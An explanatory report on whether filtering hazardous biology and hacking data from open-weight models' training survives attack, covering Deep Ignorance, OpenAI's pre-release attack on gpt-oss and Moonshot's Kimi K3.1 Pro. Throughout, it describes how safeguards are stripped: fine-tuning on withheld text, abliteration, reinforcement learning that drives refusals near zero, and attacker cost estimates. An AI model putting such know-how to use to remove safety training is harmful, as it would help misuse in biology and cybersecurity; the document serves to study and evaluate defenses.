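Larger models cost more to fine-tune, mainly because of the hardware they need. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). By the same arithmetic, 305 million tokens of fine-tuning would take about 190 exaFLOPs and cost roughly $800. The actual cost would be higher because a model this size has to run across many GPUs, and getting such a system to work is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.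 At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

O'Brien and colleagues expect a shortage of text to limit attackers more than a shortage of compute. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000, about 4,000 times as much as the attack. An attacker looking for text on real weapons would also need some expertise to tell good material from bad.

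An attacker would probably have to spend less than the $200,000, because part of it paid for exam questions and an attacker mainly needs documents to train on. Once someone has assembled a collection of documents, others can also reuse it. The WMDP developers share their biothreat papers with researchers who apply for access, so O'Brien and colleagues could attack their own models without collecting any text. If a more dangerous collection leaked, later attackers wouldn't have to assemble their own.

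Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reply that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model. The two groups therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since the other group says that the text is hard to get, while Maiwald and colleagues estimate the cost for an attacker who already has it.

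How hard the text is to get depends on the subject. Most viral protein sequences are public, which is why filtering gave protein models so little protection. Much of the text filtered out of language models' training data also comes from the public web, although the web documents that O'Brien and colleagues tried raised biothreat scores more slowly than the WMDP papers did. Cybersecurity is probably the least protected. In OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took hacking exercises for training from public competitions. A program can check whether a model has solved such an exercise, so the model can learn by trial and error without text explaining the answer.

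The skill needed for fine-tuning is harder to quantify. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists technical sophistication among the attributes of possible attackers that a developer should consider before releasing a model. Many people who might misuse biology can't fine-tune a large language model, but as Tse and colleagues point out, they don't have to if somebody else has published a fine-tuned one. Coding agents are also making fine-tuning easier for people with less experience.

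### Getting the knowledge from other models

An attacker with too little text on a filtered subject might have another model write more. None of the main filtering studies has tested how well accurate machine-written text restores a model's knowledge of such a subject. Wallace and colleagues used machine-written data to teach skills, with limited success. They trained gpt-oss to find errors that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted into laboratory protocols, but gpt-oss remained worse than human experts at this. They also trained it on a stronger model's successful solutions to hacking exercises, but its performance didn't improve. Missing facts may be easier to teach this way than skills, so these results don't rule out the method.

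An attacker who has a model that can write accurate text about a hazardous subject could use that model directly, because it must already contain knowledge of the subject. Moving that knowledge into a filtered model is worth the trouble only if the filtered model is much better at something else, such as planning or carrying out long tasks. This could well be the case when a developer releases a filtered model that is more capable than any available unfiltered one.

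Other open-weight models limit what any single developer can achieve by filtering. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a modelling study of the effects of keeping weights private, cites UK AISI's July 2026 estimate that, on cybersecurity tasks, the leading open-weight models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Open models can also be very cheap to run. At advertised prices, a test using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

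Filtering matters most when the model would otherwise be the first open-weight model with a dangerous capability. Its benefit shrinks once a comparable unfiltered model is available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cautions that the time between two releases is not the same as how long a particular attacker is delayed. Some attackers would switch to a new model within days, and others might never switch.

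### Why O'Brien now thinks filtering is not enough

In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, joint first author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune the model on relevant data or provide the information in the prompt. He worried that his work had "painted a too rosy picture" of filtering, and that companies were treating it as a robust solution.

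He does not dispute the paper's experiments, which had already shown that filtered models answer well when the prompt contains the relevant abstract. He objects that the paper concentrated on what filtering can do. In hindsight, he thinks it should have considered the attacker's point of view and concluded that filtering prevents learning but doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

O'Brien also thinks the paper underestimated the risk from attackers who give a model a search tool. The paper argued in a footnote that the model would add little in such cases, because a person could use the search tool directly. He now attributes this to thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026 he was using Claude agents around the clock to automate his experiments. He found them enormously helpful even though he can program himself, which shows that a model can add a lot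 to work a person could do without it.

The argument is convincing for work on a computer. It is less certain for biology, where an agent can read papers and plan experiments but someone still has to do the laboratory work. Nobody has measured how much a filtered model working as an agent would help a person who already has the papers.

O'Brien wants open-weight models that lack knowledge of the hazardous subject and cannot reason about it when someone supplies the text. He thinks this requires new science rather than larger versions of known methods. He also thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time, but not as models become more capable, so he urges developers of open-weight models to invest heavily in tamper resistance now.

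*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) looked for a way to remove a dangerous capability after a test has revealed it. The method had to withstand adversarial fine-tuning and abliteration, an edit to the weights that stops a model from refusing, and it had to leave related and unrelated skills intact. The study tested unlearning methods and methods that try to locate a capability inside the model, using recall of facts and running code as harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities. None of the methods met all the requirements. The paper also points out that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough compute could train a new model from scratch, so the realistic aim is to make recovery as difficult as possible.

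O'Brien's post drew several objections. One commenter asked which companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, having seen little about it from open-weight developers. Another argued that the worry was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models under the name of a strong one. O'Brien answered that Kimi K3.1 Pro was hard to dismiss as inconsequential. The second commenter replied that the version already available might be strong, but expected the weights, which Moonshot had not yet released, to be much less impressive.

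Another participant had become more optimistic about filtering. The discussion also included a question from the British MP Sarah Edwards, who asked at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026 why models need to be trained on everything. She suggested that models for specific public-sector tasks would be easier to contain. This would mean leaving out most subjects instead of a few dangerous ones, which might suit simple tasks. But a model needs a broad body of text to learn language at all, as shown by the failed attempt in *Exclusive Unlearning* to train one only on approved text.

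### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

A developer can test its safeguards by attacking its own model before releasing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and at least $1 million of compute, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is about 20,000 times the cost of the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models.

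The researchers mostly used reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
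|---|---|---|
| Training material | Public and internal biology questions, faulty protocols, web research tasks | 264 hacking exercises |
| Tools | Web browser | Terminal and web browser |
| Main tests | Laboratory troubleshooting, unwritten practical knowledge, written questions on biological threats | Professional-level hacking exercises, attacks on simulated networks |
| Effect of the training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gains at most |
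| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others | No better on any test |

The refusals had hidden a lot of ability. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the safety-trained model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still scored below the experts at debugging laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model, when both could browse the web.

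Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing the refusals and adding the browser, neither of which filtering can prevent. A model with a browser can look up facts it never learned, so its score may be a poor measure of what the filter kept out of its weights. Some of their tests were harder to solve by browsing. In one, experts with doctorates wrote questions about 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online.

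Browsing was much less useful in cybersecurity. The model did not try it in 74% of attempts, and it found something helpful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. The model dates from 2025, and the agents of late 2026 are far better at long tasks, so each new model needs its own test.

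### Did the filter in gpt-oss make a difference?

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss to remove harmful content, and hazardous biological knowledge in particular, using filters first developed for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues examined the effect of this cut by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that kept the full amount of biology data. They used the same material to train o4-mini not to refuse.

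The two models performed similarly on general and biology tests, so halving the biology data had no substantial effect. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains in safety. They also suggest that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology data.

Neither conclusion is strong evidence about how well a strict filter works. A model can learn most of what a dataset contains from half of it, especially when the same facts appear in many documents. The comparison therefore doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly all the documents on their forget domain and saw a clear drop in knowledge of it. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways, since they were not trained as a matched pair.

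The study did not test how well the filter withstands fine-tuning on the text it removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training the model on the removed documents might have made it more capable than reinforcement learning did. OpenAI was better placed than any outsider to try this, because it had the documents and the compute. Without that test, the study's results show how dangerous gpt-oss became under one strong attack, but not how much of the remaining safety came from filtering.

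OpenAI based its release decision partly on how little gpt-oss seemed to add to what other models already offered. This is reasonable for judging one release, but Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on it alone, because a series of models could each be only slightly more dangerous than the last and still reach a high level of risk. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models the way they fine-tuned gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

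### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking skills

In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 trained further with much more reinforcement learning, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general midtraining data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, according to the most detailed outside account, Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

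Moonshot removed the security-related data at both stages and kept general programming tasks. It then measured the effect with an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run any code it chose. The table includes figures for other models, taken from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

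| Model | Tasks solved | Share of a 21-task test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is calculated, because the published accounts don't give the number of tasks. All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If there were only 21, the model trained without the removed data completed two fewer tasks, which could easily be chance. Even with 42 tasks, the difference would be only four.

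Even if the drop is real, it is small. The version trained with the data left in scored about 57 points higher than K3, and removing the data prevented less than 10 points of that gain. An attacker who wanted the best open model on this test could also have downloaded DeepSeek's. But K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model if the data had been left in, so the removal may have kept Moonshot from setting a new record for open models on this test.

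One reason for the weak effect may be that the removal came late. K3 already solved a third of the tasks, and leaving out security data afterwards could not remove what it had learned in pretraining. The other likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill. A commenter raised this problem when O'Brien announced the *Deep Ignorance* results in 2025, arguing that a capable enough model could work out withheld knowledge from the science it was allowed to learn. Preventing that would require removing the science too, or making the model worse at reasoning. The objection seems stronger for cybersecurity than for virology, where many details come from experiments and cannot be worked out by reasoning alone.

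Moonshot published the weights, and they can be downloaded from its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It had promised in its launch post to release them by 4 November, and TechNode confirmed the release the next day.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether fine-tuning would restore the lost points. Maier describes a comparison of models trained with and without the security data, but no attempt to fine-tune the released one. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, mentions no such attempt either. Recovery would probably be easy, because the base model already had some of the skill and public software flaws provide plenty of practice material, but this is a guess based on other models.

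Outside tests suggest that the released Kimi model is highly capable and that its release was consequential. In an evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, the earlier K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network.

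Moonshot's stated principle is that its open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. The company says K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and the comparison with a model from June is consistent with that. It also argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. But the principle is about how K3.1 Pro compares with closed models, whose developers can monitor users and withdraw access. It doesn't require the filter to be durable or the released model to be weak.

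### Should a developer release a filtered model?

Hardly anyone argues that filtering is sufficient by itself. *Deep Ignorance* calls it "a promising layer of defense" in its abstract. A developer could still treat it as sufficient by filtering the data, reporting a lower score and releasing the weights without testing anything else.

The more common position is that filtering should be one safeguard among several. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that excludes collections of exploits, malware code and practical hacking methods from its training data, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Combining the two makes sense for a hosted model, but the refusals add little once the weights are public.

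Maiwald and colleagues suggest instead combining filtering with controls on who can get the model or the data needed to retrain it. Controlling access to the model rules out a fully open release. The release could go ahead if only the data were controlled, but this works only if the dangerous data isn't already public and related data can't replace it. Their protein results suggest that controlling data could work for newly collected viral sequences. It could hardly work for hacking, because the relevant skills and exercises are widely available.

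O'Brien worries that filtering gives false reassurance. He suggests that one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of using it to appear safer than the test results justify. Moonshot published a figure of 81%, so the scores themselves do not mislead anyone, and Maier praises the company for reporting the comparison at all. But people may remember only that Moonshot cut the model's hacking skills, and not how much skill remained.

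Filtering can be worth doing even though it can give false reassurance. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, it required little compute, did little harm to general ability, and its effects survived fine-tuning on unrelated text. A developer who has already decided to release the weights therefore has good reason to filter out specialised biology. Relying on filtering to justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous is much harder to defend, because that requires evidence of how well filtering withstands a capable attacker.

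### What would support a claim of durability?

Developers have to supply most of this evidence, because outsiders don't have the removed data or an unfiltered version of the model. The next table compares the evidence from the three best-documented cases.

| Evidence | *Deep Ignorance* | gpt-oss | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages filtered | Pretraining and annealing | Pretraining | Midtraining and reinforcement learning |
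| Matching model without the filter | Yes | No, only a rough comparison with o4-mini | Yes, for the stages filtered |
| Fine-tuning on the withheld subject | Yes, on 305 million tokens | Yes, but not on the removed documents | None reported |
| Effort needed for parity | More than the attack used | Not measured | Not measured |
| Missing information supplied or searchable | Yes, in the prompt | Yes, through browsing | Source code and a hint, with no search test reported |
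| Comparison with other open models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most important missing item is a recovery curve, which shows how the filtered model's score rises with fine-tuning until it matches the unfiltered model's. A developer should report the tokens, the number of different examples and the compute used for each point, so that readers can judge the attack by whichever resource they think is scarce. The curve should show the most successful attack, not the average, and include fine-tuning on unrelated text. If the filtered model never matches the unfiltered one, the developer can claim only that it withstood the amount of fine-tuning tested.

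The developer also needs to say what the base model knew before filtering began. For K3.1 Pro, a low score after filtering would have meant little if K3 had learned the same skills in pretraining. The number of test questions matters too, because a drop of 9.5 points on 21 tasks is much weaker evidence than the same drop on a thousand.

Testers should then repeat the recovery test with the model working as an agent, with a browser and relevant documents. If a filtered agent with these tools does as well as an unfiltered one, the filter gives little protection against anyone who can supply the same tools, even if the model relearns the facts slowly. Running the best available open model on the same tasks would also help, since an attacker may prefer to download that one.

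Publishing all of this could help attackers. For this reason, Maiwald and colleagues withheld their model weights, the removed data and their fine-tuning code, but reported the budgets and results. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, which was easier to justify because the models had less knowledge of biology than others already available. A company with a more dangerous model could publish the curve and give the unfiltered version, the removed data and the attack code only to an outside evaluator such as UK AISI. The evaluator could then search for an attack that needs fewer resources while the company can still decide not to release the weights.
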